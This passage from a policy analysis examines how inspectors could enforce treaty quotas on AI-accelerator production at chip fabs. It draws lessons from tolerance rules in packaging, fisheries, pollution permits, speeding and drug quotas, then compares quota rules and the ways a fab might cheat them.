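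3. No pack that falls short by more than twice that error may carry the mark.

Inspectors check the second condition by sampling. From a batch of more than 3,200 packs, they draw 80. They pass the batch if at most three are too light and reject it if seven or more are. If four to six are too light, they draw another 80 and pass the batch if at most eight of the 160 are too light. Under this plan, a batch in which 2.5 per cent of the packs are too light passes about 98 per cent of the time.

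If that were the only check, a packer with a good machine could underfill every bag. Suppose the contents vary with a standard deviation of 3 g. The packer could set the machine to 490.9 g, and only 2.5 per cent of bags would fall below the 485 g floor. The packer would save 9.1 g a bag, or about nine tonnes of rice per million bags, and pass nearly every inspection. A more precise machine could be set closer to the floor and would save more rice.

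The average requirement removes that gain. For a batch of more than 500 packs, inspectors compare the average of 50 packs with the stated quantity, allowing a shortfall of 0.38 standard deviations for sampling error. With the 3 g machine, the batch fails if the sample averages less than about 498.9 g. The packer aiming at 490.9 g would fail every time. One aiming at 499 g would fail about 38 per cent of inspections, and would have a more than 99 per cent chance of failing at least one of ten. An honest packer whose average is exactly 500 g fails one inspection in 200.

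A one-gram shortfall is a third of the standard deviation of a single bag's weight, so nobody could detect it by weighing bags one at a time. It is 2.4 times the standard deviation of a 50-bag average. The minimum weight for each bag protects a customer from getting a badly underfilled one, and the rule on the average protects customers from a packer who slightly underfills every bag.

The tolerance also falls as a percentage for bigger packs, from 9 per cent at 50 g to 3 per cent at 500 g and 1.5 per cent from 1 kg up. A quota could likewise set a smaller percentage for bigger fabs. Packers who don't weigh every pack must also keep records of their production checks, including any corrections, and show them to inspectors.

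For a fab, the equivalent of the average rule would cap output over several years at the sum of the quotas, with a looser limit on any single year. A year of unexpectedly high yield would then only reduce the fab's later allowance, while a fab that aimed for the single-year limit every year would use up its multi-year allowance early. Checking this for declared accelerators requires no sampling. The comparison is weaker on timing, because a packer who sees the average drift can turn a dial within minutes, whereas a fab learns its yield months after it starts the wafers.

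### Logged catches in European fisheries

EU countries divide yearly catch quotas among their fleets. Skippers estimate the weight of each species at sea and enter it in a logbook, and buyers or port staff weigh the fish after landing. Under Article 14 of the EU control regulation, the estimate may differ from the landed weight by up to 10 per cent for each species, or 20 per cent if there is 100 kg or less of it. This margin lets inspectors compare the two figures even though estimates made on a moving ship are rough, but it does not allow anyone to exceed a quota.

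Honest skippers have trouble staying inside such margins. For some stocks the margin used to be 8 per cent, and MRAG's *Margin of Tolerance* (2007), a study for the British government, put observers on five fishing trips in 2005 and 2006 to see whether crews could meet it. Of the estimates for 54 catches of at least 50 kg of one species, only 20 were within 8 per cent of the landed weight, and 14 were off by more than 20 per cent.

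Skippers also erred mostly on the low side, underestimating 34 of the 54 catches and overestimating 17. The observers, who had no quota to protect, underestimated 34 as well. Both groups counted crates and multiplied by a standard weight, so the method itself probably gave low figures. A regulator who treated the skippers' underestimates as cheating would have accused people who were using the accepted method. The study covered only five trips, which the consultants did not choose at random, and the observers had no scales of their own. Still, it shows that honest errors need not average zero, although the standard test for an overrun assumes they do.

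The British fishing industry made a similar complaint when the European Commission proposed cutting the margin to 5 per cent. The NFFO's *Constant Vulnerability to Prosecution With No Purpose* gives the example of monkfish, which can lose up to 15 per cent of their weight during a trip.

#### Herring and sprat in the Baltic

The best evidence of deliberate misreporting comes from the Baltic, where herring and sprat swim together and look alike. Crews pump them into tanks by the tonne and estimate the mixture by eye or from samples. Each species has its own quota, so a skipper who is running out of quota for one can log some of that catch as the other.

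Stockholm Resilience Centre's *One fish or two fish* (2014) describes a study by Jonas Hentati-Sundberg and colleagues, who modelled what Swedish boats should have caught, given their capacity and time at sea, and compared this with what the boats reported. The boats overreported herring at first and underreported it later, and the switch followed an imbalance between the quotas. Errors from clumsy estimation would not change direction when the quotas did. But the result depends on the model, just as an inspector's judgment of a fab's scrap would depend on a yield forecast.

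Quesada, Cardinale and colleagues (2025), in *Using the Newcomb–Benford law to detect species misreporting in mixed pelagic catches*, tested Swedish records from 1999 to 2021 without modelling the catch. In many natural data sets that span several orders of magnitude, small leading digits are more common than large ones. The expected share of figures that begin with the digit d is

log₁₀(1 + 1/d)

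which gives 30 per cent for 1 and under 5 per cent for 9. Catches from two scientific surveys fitted this pattern. The fishermen's logbooks and landing declarations did not. Quesada and colleagues do not treat the mismatch as proof of misreporting, let alone of intent. Crews who round to whole crates would disturb the digits too. Swedish officials had also used the logbooks to divide the landing figures among fishing areas, so the two sets of records are not independent.

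The digit test would be useless at a fab because it needs figures that range widely. Lot yields on a mature process might all lie between 40 and 50 per cent, so almost every truthfully reported yield would begin with a 4.

In 2016 the EU loosened the 10 per cent margin for the Baltic by applying it to a boat's total catch instead of to each species, so a boat could report its total correctly while misreporting every species. The Guardian's *‘Phenomenal loophole’ in quotas could lead to massive overfishing* reported in March 2023 on confidential Commission papers about the results. In samples from one country, preliminary audits found that boats had under-reported sprat by 78 per cent and over-reported species without a quota by 819 per cent. In another, average under-reporting was 36 per cent for herring and 63 per cent for sprat.

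According to the papers, the looser margin had "incentivised" misreporting. The Commission was then arguing against governments that wanted to extend the margin to all EU waters, and the audits had no comparison group. Misreporting was also happening years before the change. Quesada and colleagues cite an estimate by Hentati-Sundberg's team that about half of the herring and sprat catch in some fleets was possibly misreported between 2002 and 2007. The wider margin probably removed a penalty for something fleets were already doing. A quota on total computing power would have the same weakness if inspectors checked only the total, because a fab could move chips between grades and still report the total correctly.

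#### The 2023 reform

The reform kept the general margin, as EUbusiness reported, but replaced the Baltic exception with a more complicated one for unsorted landings. The table shows the permitted error for a 100-tonne catch that contains 10 tonnes of sprat and half a tonne of smelt.

| Rule | Sprat (10 t) | Smelt (0.5 t) | Whole catch (100 t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General rule | 1 t | 50 kg | No separate limit |
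| Unsorted, ordinary port | 1 t | 200 kg | No separate limit |
| Unsorted, listed port | 10 t | 500 kg | 10 t |
| Baltic rule from 2016 | No separate limit | No separate limit | 10 t |

*Calculated from the rules.*

At a listed port, a skipper could leave all 10 tonnes of sprat out of the logbook and stay within the margin. The EU accepts this because the logbook estimate matters much less when someone independent weighs all the fish. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/1474* (2024) requires listed ports to have accredited independent weighers (or, in EU ports, an equivalent safeguard), cameras or similar technology, and a minimum rate of inspection.

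Few ports have met the conditions. The first list of approved ports had six in Denmark and one in Latvia, according to The Fishing Daily's *EU approves first ports for application of new margin of tolerance rules* (2025). The old Baltic exception will end by January 2028, according to the European Commission's *Second report on the implementation of the Multiannual Plan* (2024).

Outside the listed ports, governments now complain of false accusations. In the Council of the European Union's *Implementation of the provisions of Article 14 of the Fisheries Control regulation* (2025), Latvia and Lithuania reported that a quarter of Latvian inspections between July and December 2024 had found breaches for species with no quota, such as stickleback and the invasive round goby. These fish make up at most 2.5 per cent of the catch, yet almost 99 per cent of the breaches counted as serious. In the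 Council's *Difficulties in the implementation of the Control Regulation* (2026), seven countries asked the Commission to ignore errors below 50 kg. All of them except landlocked Czechia were speaking for their own fleets. Their complaint is partly justified, because a percentage of a very small quantity leaves hardly any room for error. A quota that set a separate percentage band for each minor chip grade would have the same fault.

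The evidence does not show how many boats deliberately use the 10 per cent tolerance. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026) states that misreporting made up almost 80 per cent of suspected infringements in joint Baltic inspections in 2024. Across all EU fisheries, only about one suspected infringement in eight was confirmed, but the report does not separate wrongful suspicions from weak prosecutions. The Commission's auditors also found catches weighed on unapproved scales and port staff who did not weigh everything, so the landed weight in such ports can be as unreliable as the logbook.

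EFCA (2023), the EU's fisheries control agency, lists the share of trips that exceed the margin as an indicator of compliance. A fleet that underreported its catch by 9 per cent on every trip would stay within the margin and score perfectly. Inspectors could detect the underreporting from the average signed error, as they can with packers, but they would first have to measure and subtract the bias in honest reporting that MRAG found.

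The control regulation applies something like an average rule to whole countries. As adopted in 2009, it made a country that overfished its quota repay the excess from a later quota, though this could cover only recorded catches. Repayment was one for one for overfishing of up to 5 per cent, and the multiplier rose in steps to two for overfishing beyond 50 per cent. Repeat offenders faced a further factor of 1.5.

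### Discharge permits based on a plant's own variation

MRAG's observers tested whether crews could meet a margin that the EU had already set. American water regulators start at the other end, with the variation of plants that work well. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) estimates the long-term average discharge of a well-run plant and how much its results vary, then sets the daily limit at the 99th percentile of the daily results and the monthly limit at the 95th percentile of the monthly averages. Pollution data have a long upper tail, so the EPA usually assumes that their logarithms follow a normal distribution. The limit is then

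limit = average × e^(zs − s²/2), with s² = ln(1 + CV²/n)

CV is the standard deviation of daily results divided by their average, and n is the number of samples used for each figure. The value of z is 2.326 for the 99th percentile and 1.645 for the 95th. With a CV of 0.6, which the EPA uses as a default when data are scarce, the daily limit is 3.11 times the long-term average, and the monthly limit, with four samples a month, is 1.55 times that average.

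A plant that runs exactly as the EPA intended would exceed its monthly limit in 5 per cent of months, and so at least once in 26 per cent of half-years. Each of these is legally a violation, but the EPA uses both size and frequency to decide which violations need a formal response. A plant is in "significant noncompliance" if, within six months, its monthly average exceeds the limit by any amount four times, or by 40 per cent (20 per cent for toxic pollutants) twice.

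| Plant's true average | At least one month over the limit | Significant noncompliance |
|---|---|---|
| As designed | 26% | 0.02% |
| 20% higher | 63% | 0.9% |
| 50% higher | 95% | 21% |

*Chance in a half-year, calculated for the 40 per cent rule with a CV of 0.6, four samples a month and independent months.*

The combined criteria cut an honest plant's risk by a factor of more than a thousand, but they are also lenient toward steady excess. A plant that raised its average pollution by a fifth would fall into the serious category less than once in a hundred half-years, because the permit enforces the limits and not the long-term average behind them. A fab could exploit the same gap if a chip quota copied the percentiles but left out the average.

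Many American plants discharge far less than their permits allow, which economists call overcompliance. One explanation is that discharge varies randomly, so plants may keep their average low to avoid exceeding the limit in a bad month. On the same assumptions, a plant that wanted to exceed its monthly limit only once in a hundred months would have to aim at 53 per cent of the limit with a CV of 0.6, and at 80 per cent with a CV of 0.2. Bandyopadhyay and Horowitz (2006), in *Do Plants Overcomply with Water Pollution Regulations?*, examined wastewater treatment plants and found support for this explanation.

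In *Enforcement and Over-compliance*, Shimshack and Ward (2008) studied how American pulp and paper mills responded when regulators became stricter. Mills already well below their limits cut their discharges further, even when the fines fell on other mills. If a mill's discharges were fully predictable and safely within the limit, a fine on another mill would give it no reason to change. Shimshack and Ward attribute the response partly to randomness in discharges and partly to equipment that often removes other pollutants along with the one it targets.

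Neither study cleanly separates the effect of variability from other reasons for staying under the limit. Mills may also cut pollution to please local residents, or because equipment comes in sizes that remove more pollution than required. Chip fabs would have a much stronger incentive to go right up to their limit, since each accelerator they forgo is worth thousands of dollars, while a paper mill gains little from the extra pollution.

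### Behaviour at a threshold

German speeding fines rise in steps. Traxler, Westermaier and Wohlschlegel (2018), in *Bunching on the Autobahn?*, surveyed drivers and found that they were well aware of where the steps lie. In more than 150,000 speeding tickets and 290,000 speed measurements, they found only a modest excess of drivers just below the steps.

Drivers have several reasons not to bunch tightly. Few can hold a speed to the kilometre, speedometers read high, and the police usually deduct 3 km/h, or 3 per cent above 100 km/h, for measurement error, so penalties start at a higher measured speed than the sign suggests. A fab is in much the same position early in the year. Late in the year, when it has tested most of its wafers, it can control its output far more precisely than a driver can control speed, so its bunching would probably be sharper.

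People who report their own measurements can place them exactly where they want relative to a limit. Chinese cities used to publish a daily air-pollution index and count the days on which it did not exceed 100 as "blue-sky days". Superiors judged local officials by this count. In *"Effortless Perfection"*, Ghanem and Zhang (2014) tested the reports for a sudden drop in frequency just above 100, which weather and traffic would not cause. About half of the cities reported levels of PM10, fine airborne dust, with such a drop. The suspicious reports also tended to come on days when an outsider would have had the most trouble noticing manipulation.

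A jump at the cut-off reveals only the tampering that happens near it. Later evidence suggests that the reports were also too low in general. Greenstone, He, Jia and Liu (2022), in *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, studied the switch to automatic monitors that sent their readings straight to the central government. Within cities, reported PM10 rose by 35 per cent as soon as the monitors were installed, and stayed higher. Actual pollution would not have risen that much on the day of installation, so the increase points to earlier under-reporting. A test for bunching at 100 alone would have missed most of that gap.

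These two cases differ in who controls the figure. Drivers had to change their actual speed, and the thresholds affected it only a little, whereas officials only had to change a report, and the distortion was large. A fab that adjusts its wafer starts is in the drivers' position, and one that decides for itself which dies count as good is in the officials'. Self-declared yields are therefore a bigger concern for an inspector than an openly planned overrun.

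### Drug quotas and process losses

The closest parallel to a chip quota is the American limit on making controlled drugs, which Al Ramiah and colleagues took as a model. Each year the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) sets a national total for every substance in the two strictest legal categories, such as oxycodone and amphetamine, and divides it among the manufacturers. Making more than the assigned amount is illegal, and the law includes no percentage tolerance.

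The DEA has flexibility in how it sets quotas. Under the Controlled Substances Act, it must consider a firm's expected sales, stocks, production cycle and "yield and stability problems", along with emergencies such as strikes and fires. A firm can apply for an increase during the year. The law also exempts from quotas the small amounts of other controlled substances that a licensed process unavoidably creates, and lets the government restrict what happens to them. Under a chip quota, the nearest equivalent would be surplus good dies from a run with unusually high yield, which a fab could legally hold under seal.

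The DEA also applies a tolerance to stocks. For decades, its regulations let a manufacturer plan for a stock equal to 50 per cent of its yearly sales. If the stock rose above 65 per cent, the firm's quota stopped automatically until the stock fell below 60 per cent. The DEA lowered these allowances in 2023. The gap between the two thresholds keeps a firm's quota from being repeatedly suspended and restored. The DEA also subtracts existing stocks when it sets the next quota, so a surplus in one year reduces what the firm may make in the next. This has the same effect as the average requirement.

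For each batch, a maker of finished medicines must also record how much of the substance it used, how much it lost and why, and the theoretical and actual yield. An inspector can compare the batches with one another and with other firms' figures for the same product. Like a fab's test map, these records come from the manufacturer, which could falsify them, but it would have to do so consistently across many batches.

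Al Ramiah and colleagues distinguish enforcement that prevents a violation from enforcement that punishes it afterwards. They compare the first to withholding payroll tax from wages and the second to collecting unpaid tax later. Much of the enforcement under the drug rules is preventive. A company that presses tablets needs a procurement quota before it can buy the active ingredient. A chip regime could ration high-bandwidth memory in the same way.

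Firms do not always use their full quota. In a joint letter of August 2023, during a shortage of medicines for attention disorders, the DEA and the US Food and Drug Administration stated that amphetamine makers had sold only about 70 per cent of their 2022 quota and could have made about a billion more doses. Labour, factory capacity and commercial choices can all explain the shortfall, so it should not be read as overcompliance. It shows that total output can stay well under a cap while buyers go short, which would matter to governments with a stake in chip supply.

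### From these cases to a few fabs

In each of these fields, the tolerance on a single result does not limit the average. Only the packaging directive tests the average directly. The stock account serves a similar purpose for drugs, as does repayment for national fish quotas. Discharge permits and the logbook margin have no such rule, so both leave room for a steady excess.

The cases also show the value of a second figure recorded independently of the regulated party. The weighers in listed ports and the automatic monitors in Chinese cities did more than a narrower margin could have. Changing the width of the margin did not solve the EU's problem in the Baltic. Audits found large-scale misreporting of herring and sprat under the looser margin of 2016, and the stricter rules of the 2023 reform turned small errors in reporting stickleback into serious breaches.

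The EPA's method bases the width of the band on the variation at plants known to run well, which gives a defensible number. The method would be hard to apply to a new chip process, because only a few fabs would run it, and each would know that its own figures set the band. Inspectors in Europe, by contrast, can learn the usual range of honest error from tens of thousands of boats.

| Field | Closest parallel at a fab | Main difference from a few fabs under a treaty |
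|---|---|---|
| Packaged goods | Yearly output judged together over several years | Thousands of separate packs an hour, and a machine that the packer can adjust at once |
| Logged catches | Good dies declared before packaging | Many small boats, none of which matters much alone |
| Discharge permits | A limit set from normal variation | Little profit in going right up to the limit |
| Speeding | Planning output just below a step | Drivers cannot steer precisely, and they have no influence over the police |
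| Air-quality reports | A government reporting on a fab it depends on | A central government above the cities could install its own monitors |
| Drug quotas | A cap with allowances for losses and stocks | One national agency licenses private firms and can withdraw the licence |

The last two differences would be the hardest to overcome. A treaty body would have no authority like Beijing's over its cities or the DEA's over drug companies. It would be more like the EU, where the governments that run the inspections also represent the fishing fleets, and several of them campaigned for a wider margin in the Baltic and elsewhere. But the European Commission can audit a member state and take it to court. Neither the United States nor China has accepted such an authority over its chipmakers, and each would have only a few fabs to defend, so a single finding against one plant would become a dispute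 between governments.

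## A complete quota rule worked through for one fab

An inspectorate with only a few fabs to watch could test its rules on paper before applying them. Here we test them on the example fab, which has a quota of a million accelerators a year and processes about 36,000 wafers a year, with 62 dies on each and a yield of 44.9 per cent. No fab has worked under any of the rules below, so every result is a calculation from stated assumptions.

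### How large an honest overrun can be

An honest fab can cut wafer starts but not the wafers already in the line, so the share of a year's output in the line limits how far it can accidentally exceed its quota. The earlier estimate assumed three months from wafer start to test, which puts a quarter of the year's output in the line.

Advanced chips now take longer than that. The Semiconductor Industry Association, an American trade group, gave an average of about 12 weeks for all wafers and 14 to 20 weeks for advanced processes, in an article that EMSNow reprinted. A rule of thumb from ECIA, a trade group for electronic components, is that fabs take 1 to 1.5 days per mask layer, so a 5-nanometre chip, which can have 100 layers, can take 100 to 150 days. *Rapidus bets on ultra-fast cycle time at 2nm* (van Gerven, 2025) gives a typical cycle of 120 days for 2-nanometre chips. That figure comes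 from Rapidus, a Japanese start-up that promises 50 days and has a reason to make its rivals look slow, but it is within both trade groups' ranges.

*From Latency to Reaction* (2025), by the chip equipment makers' association SEMI, estimates that cycle times have grown by 14.8 per cent a year since 2020. Growth at that rate would double them in five years, which is hard to reconcile with the other figures.

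A 120-day cycle puts a third of the year's output in the line. If defect density falls from 0.10 to 0.09, those wafers give 8.3 per cent more good dies than planned. That is 27,400 dies, or 2.7 per cent of the quota, compared with 2.1 per cent for a three-month cycle. The overrun is the same whichever production step improved, because when the first better wafer reaches the tester, every wafer behind it has already had the improved step or soon will. The fab therefore always learns of the improvement with a full line of affected wafers still to come.

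The surplus remains only if the better yield shows up less than ten days before the year's last wafers go in, because with ten days or more the fab can cancel all of it by starting fewer wafers.

| Time from wafer start to finish | Every flaw kills a die (+8.3%) | Flaws cluster, c = 2 (+6.0%) | Eight spare blocks (+3.3%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 days | 11,400 | 8,200 | 4,500 |
| 12 weeks | 19,200 | 13,700 | 7,600 |
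| 120 days | 27,400 | 19,600 | 10,900 |
| 20 weeks | 31,900 | 22,900 | 12,700 |

*Largest accidental surplus of good dies when defect density falls by 10 per cent, calculated for the example fab.*

Wafer testing and dicing take another one to four weeks, according to the research group Epoch AI. Four weeks would add at most 0.6 per cent of the quota to the figures in the first column. A fab could learn of a change sooner by sending a few urgent lots ahead of the queue, which Rapidus says it can finish in 15 days. That would help with a change at an early step, but a change at a late step benefits wafers that are already most of the way through production, and the fab would still have those wafers however early it learned of the change.

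Turning a finished wafer into a shipped accelerator takes about ten more weeks in Epoch AI's model. SemiAnalysis put the whole process at about seven months for boards carrying AMD's MI300X, which has an unusually complicated package. This last stage adds nothing to the accidental overrun, because the fab already knows how many good dies it has and can stop packaging when it reaches the quota. But the rule has to specify the date on which a chip counts. The example fab makes about 19,200 accelerators a week, so ten weeks' production, or 192,000, could otherwise be counted in either of two years. Sales are a poor guide to that date because chips can sit unsold. Epoch AI cites a Reuters report that Nvidia held about 700,000 unsold H200s, the H100's successor, at the end of 2025.

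For a young process, the calculations below use a σ of 2 per cent of the quota, which treats a late shift of this size as ordinary bad luck. That may be too strict or too generous, so the last part of the section tries other values. For a mature process with a well-known yield, σ is only the 0.26 per cent that comes from differences between lots.

### Four rules compared

The rules differ in what inspectors count and what they do about an excess:

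- Zero tolerance: inspectors count the dies that the fab declares good, and any number above a million brings a fine.
- A 2 per cent band: the same count, but the fine applies only above 1,020,000.
- Wafer starts: inspectors count wafers and multiply by an expected yield. They raise an alarm if the fab declares an output more than 3σ below the result.
- Full count: inspectors account for every die and register every finished accelerator. The fab stops packaging at a million, and its surplus good dies go under seal until a later quota or are destroyed.

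The honest fab has the young process and accepts a 1 per cent chance a year of being accused. The cheat has the mature process. Each extra accelerator is worth $20,000 to it and the fine is $1.95 billion, so its most profitable choice is to accept the same 1 per cent risk.

| Rule | Honest fab's chance of accusation if it aims at the quota | Output it gives up to cut that chance to 1% | Cheat's best overrun |
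|---|---|---|---|
| Zero tolerance | 50% | 46,500 | None in the open; nobody checks the scrap |
| 2% band | 16% | 26,500 | 14,000 in the open; nobody checks the scrap |
| Wafer starts | 0.13% | None | 60,000 hidden |
| Full count | 1% | None, but it must seal or destroy its surplus | None that pays |

*Accelerators a year, calculated from the assumptions above.*

Under zero tolerance, an honest fab has to aim 4.7 per cent below its quota, which loses it $930 million a year at $20,000 per accelerator. The tolerance band reduces the margin to 2.7 per cent and the loss to $530 million. For a cheating fab, the band is 7.7σ wide, so it can plan to exceed the quota by 1.4 per cent, gain about $280 million a year and expect to pay $19.5 million in fines. If it keeps correcting its wafer starts until the last possible week, only the lots still in the line are uncertain, so its σ falls to 0.15 per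 cent and its overrun rises to 16,500 accelerators.

No single band suits both fabs. A band of 0.6 per cent would hold the mature fab at its quota but force the young fab to give up 40,500 accelerators. The fine is fixed, so inspectors would also have to confiscate the excess. Otherwise, an overrun of more than about 110,000 accelerators would be more profitable than shaving.

The 14,000 accelerators are on the books, so a registry can follow them to a monitored data centre, but the 60,000 under the wafer-start rule are never recorded. A fab knows its true yield before it declares anything, so in an average year it can declare 6 per cent less than it made and keep the difference without risk of setting off the alarm. When yield is higher than forecast, it can keep more. A σ of 2 per cent is also too low for this rule. Inspectors who never see test results can't correct their forecast during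 the year, and if defect density stays 10 per cent off all year, their error is about 8 per cent. With a σ of 8 per cent, the fab could hide 240,000 accelerators.

Finding the 60,000 accelerators afterwards would be difficult. Split among eight sites, they would make clusters of 7,500, below the size that satellites reliably detect. Koopmanschap and Barten also report that, of 20.2 million frontier AI chips in one count, 3.36 million outside China had no large identified owner. Adding up several years of output would expose a fab that diverted 3σ every year, since after two years the shortfall would be 6σ, while typical chance variation would be only about 1.4σ. But if inspectors updated their forecast from the fab's own reports, the forecast would fall to match them and the shortfall would no longer show.

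### How the full count works

1. Inspectors record each wafer that enters the line. The year's wafers have about 2.23 million die positions.
2. The fab tests the dies and deposits an encrypted copy of the results the same day. Before anyone can move the rejects, inspectors draw one in a hundred at random, or about 34 a day, and retest them on their own equipment.
3. Good dies go to packaging until the register shows a million accelerators. The fab puts any further good dies into a sealed container.
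4. Rejected dies and failed packages stay in a monitored store until inspectors watch their destruction.
5. Each month, inspectors subtract the dies in accelerators, under seal, in the store and destroyed from the number of positions that have left the line. They add any unexplained remainder to a running total and test it.

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues already contains some of these pieces. Each government would submit a register of the AI chips in its country's large clusters, with serial numbers where available, and update it at least every 90 days. The example fab makes 247,000 accelerators in 90 days, so its own register would have to be updated continuously. The draft's article on production seems intended to require this, since it provides for immediate tracking of new chips.

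Sealing the surplus costs little. In the worst case at a 120-day cycle, the fab seals 27,400 dies, which weigh about 41 kilograms. At Epoch AI's median price of $18,500 for a 4-nanometre wafer, the dies cost about $17 million to make. Packaging them first would tie up about $95 million, using Epoch AI's estimate of $3,480 for the parts of each H200. The fab should therefore seal bare dies. The next year it would release them first and start about 900 fewer wafers. Sealing is a well-established technique, and Scher and colleagues cite more than 23,000 IAEA seals in use at nuclear plants.

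A sealed store is a stockpile, which the production limit in the treaty draft is partly meant to prevent. A government that left the agreement could break the seals and have working accelerators about eight weeks later, if it had the memory and packaging capacity. But the fab's line holds enough unfinished wafers at any time to yield about 329,000 good dies, twelve times as many as the store, so the store adds little to what such a government would have anyway. Capping the store at 50,000 dies and destroying any excess would keep that addition small. The draft treats surplus chips as functional until inspectors certify their destruction, so it would also have to be changed to count a sealed die toward the annual limit in the year it is released, not the year it passes its test.

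### Three ways to cheat the full count

#### False scrap

A fab can mark good dies as rejects, but it gains nothing unless it removes them from the scrap before inspectors watch the scrap being destroyed.

Inspectors retest 12,255 rejects a year. If 2 per cent of rejects are working dies that failed through honest test errors, as assumed earlier, inspectors find about 245 of them, and a limit of 281 gives an honest fab the 1 per cent chance of accusation used in the comparison. A fab that mislabels 3,700 good dies in a year has an even chance of crossing the limit, and one that mislabels 6,600 is caught 95 per cent of the time. If a fab mislabels 3,700 every year, a test on the three-year total catches it 94 per cent of the time. With a $1.95 billion fine, mislabelling even the first few hundred dies raises the expected fine by more than those dies are worth.

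However, the retest can miss swapped dies. An honest fab's scrap contains about 24,500 working dies, more than the whole 2 per cent band. If a fab found these dies itself and swapped them for broken ones, inspectors would find fewer working dies in the scrap. Inspectors therefore also need to check die identities when the scrap is destroyed. If they read one die in a hundred, they have a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one of 500 swapped dies. This check misses dies too damaged to read. If these make up 5 per cent of rejects, there are about 61,000 of them a year, so the fab should have to keep each wafer's rejects together.

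#### An inflated yield allowance

Suppose the fab persuades the inspectorate to expect a yield of 42.9 per cent instead of 44.9. It can then start about 1,700 extra wafers, which give it 46,600 more good dies than it needs. Under the wafer-start rule it can hide them all, since its declaration matches the forecast exactly. Under the full count, the extra dies go under seal and reduce the next year's production, so the fab gains only a larger store of sealed dies from its lie.

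Packaging needs the same treatment. Epoch AI models yields of 95 to 99 per cent for the mature version of TSMC's main packaging method. If an agreement allowed for losses of 5 per cent and the fab lost only 1 per cent, it could finish 42,000 extra accelerators and report them as failures. The agreement should instead make no fixed allowance for losses and require the fab to present every failed package. At those yields, the fab would have between 10,000 and 53,000 failures a year, few enough for inspectors to test them all.

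#### A new product's ramp

The full count uses no yield forecast, so fast learning affects it little. Suppose yield grows by 7 per cent a month, as the fab expects, until the last four months, when growth rises to 8 per cent, too late for a correction. The surplus is about 10,000 dies, or 1 per cent of the quota, and goes under seal.

The retest is affected more because its limit depends on the share of working dies in an honest fab's scrap, which nobody knows for a new product with a new test program. If the true figure were 2.5 per cent instead of 2, inspectors would accuse an honest fab in 93 per cent of years. According to the trade group's article, perfecting a new chip's production takes about 24 weeks. During that period, it would be safer to treat working dies found in the scrap as a correction and move them to the sealed store without accusing the fab. Inspectors would use the results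 to set the limit for later months.

The pass mark is harder to handle. A maker launching a large chip with spare blocks may at first sell only flawless dies and later accept those with one dead block. Under the earlier assumptions about spares, this would make about 480,000 of a year's rejects saleable. A fab could deliberately set a strict pass mark, and retesting the dies with the fab's own test program would confirm every result. Inspectors therefore have to test whether a die can compute, not whether it meets the product's specification. Dies that work but miss the mark should be sealed with the surplus. Storing 480,000 of them would far exceed the store's cap, so the maker would have to choose early on between declaring a cheaper product and destroying the dies.

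### A ladder of responses

A single test that leads straight to a large fine has to be very strict to protect the honest fab. Inspectors can use a more sensitive test if crossing the limit has only mild consequences at first:

1. Explanation. If the retest or the running total crosses a 5 per cent limit (271 working dies in the retest), the fab has 14 days to account for the difference.
2. Deduction. Dies that remain missing come off the next quota one for one, whatever the reason.
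3. Audit. Inspectors open the deposited test results for the disputed dies and check them against the physical dies, the wafer maps and the use of memory and packaging parts.
4. Fine. The fab pays only if the audit finds evidence of falsification, such as a die marked as a reject whose original results show a pass.
5. Halt. If inspectors can no longer track production, the fab stops making AI chips until they can.

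If an audit wrongly confirms one suspicion in twenty and its errors are independent of the first test, an honest fab's chance of a fine is 0.25 per cent a year, or once in 400 years. A fab that mislabels 3,700 dies reaches the audit in 73 per cent of years. Both figures improve on those for the single test at the 1 per cent limit, provided the audit almost always recognises real falsification. Retesting more scrap would not be an adequate audit on its own, because a wrong assumption about honest test errors would distort the larger sample in the same way.

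The time limits follow from how quickly someone could use a missing die. Packaging, final assembly and testing take about eight weeks, so inspectors have less than two months to finish the audit before a stolen die could be in use. Finished accelerators leave less time, but the treaty draft requires 14 days' notice and the technical body's approval before any transfer of AI chips. At the example fab's rate, that keeps about 38,000 accelerators available for inspection.

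Governments could block the later steps. In the draft, the Executive Council approves challenge inspections (inspections of suspected violations), and its proactive decisions need consensus. If approving an inspection counts as such a decision, the United States or China could block an audit of its own fab. The numbers should therefore trigger the explanation and the deduction automatically, and the fab's operating terms should include the audit from the start. The draft already provides a basis for the halt, because it stops production wherever tracking is not feasible. The halt requires no proof of intent, though either government could veto the technical body's decision.

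### Changing the assumptions

The cost of the two rules based on declared good dies depends heavily on σ:

| σ of the honest fab | Given up under zero tolerance | Given up under the 2% band | Accused under the band when aiming at the quota |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.26% | 6,000 | None | Almost never |
| 1% | 23,300 | 3,300 | 2.3% |
| 2% | 46,500 | 26,500 | 16% |
| 2.7% | 62,800 | 42,800 | 23% |

*Accelerators a year at a 1 per cent accusation risk.*

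A fab with σ of 2 per cent that accepted a 5 per cent risk would give up 32,900 accelerators under zero tolerance and 12,900 under the band. At a risk of one in a thousand, the figures would be 61,800 and 41,800. The 2.7 per cent in the last row matches the surplus at a 120-day cycle. A chip with many spare blocks would be closer to the 1 per cent row. An inspectorate could therefore justify the band for some chips but not for others made in the same fab.

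Under the full count, σ affects only how much the fab has to seal. This holds only if the count is complete, so the rule is most sensitive to undeclared wafers. A hundred wafers that inspectors never recorded would yield about 2,800 good dies that no later check would cover, and a fab that could run them secretly would have no reason to falsify its scrap. The instruments on the machines and the purchase records therefore matter more here than the retests do.

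Retesting one reject in a hundred is a weaker check at a small fab. With a quota of 100,000 and the same yield, inspectors would retest only about 1,230 dies a year, and the fab would have an even chance of hiding 1,160 mislabelled dies, or 1.2 per cent of its quota, compared with 0.4 per cent at the example fab. Ten such fabs could together hide 11,600 dies, each with an even chance of avoiding detection. Retesting 12,000 rejects a year at every fab, whatever its size, would reduce the 1,160 dies at each small fab to about 370.
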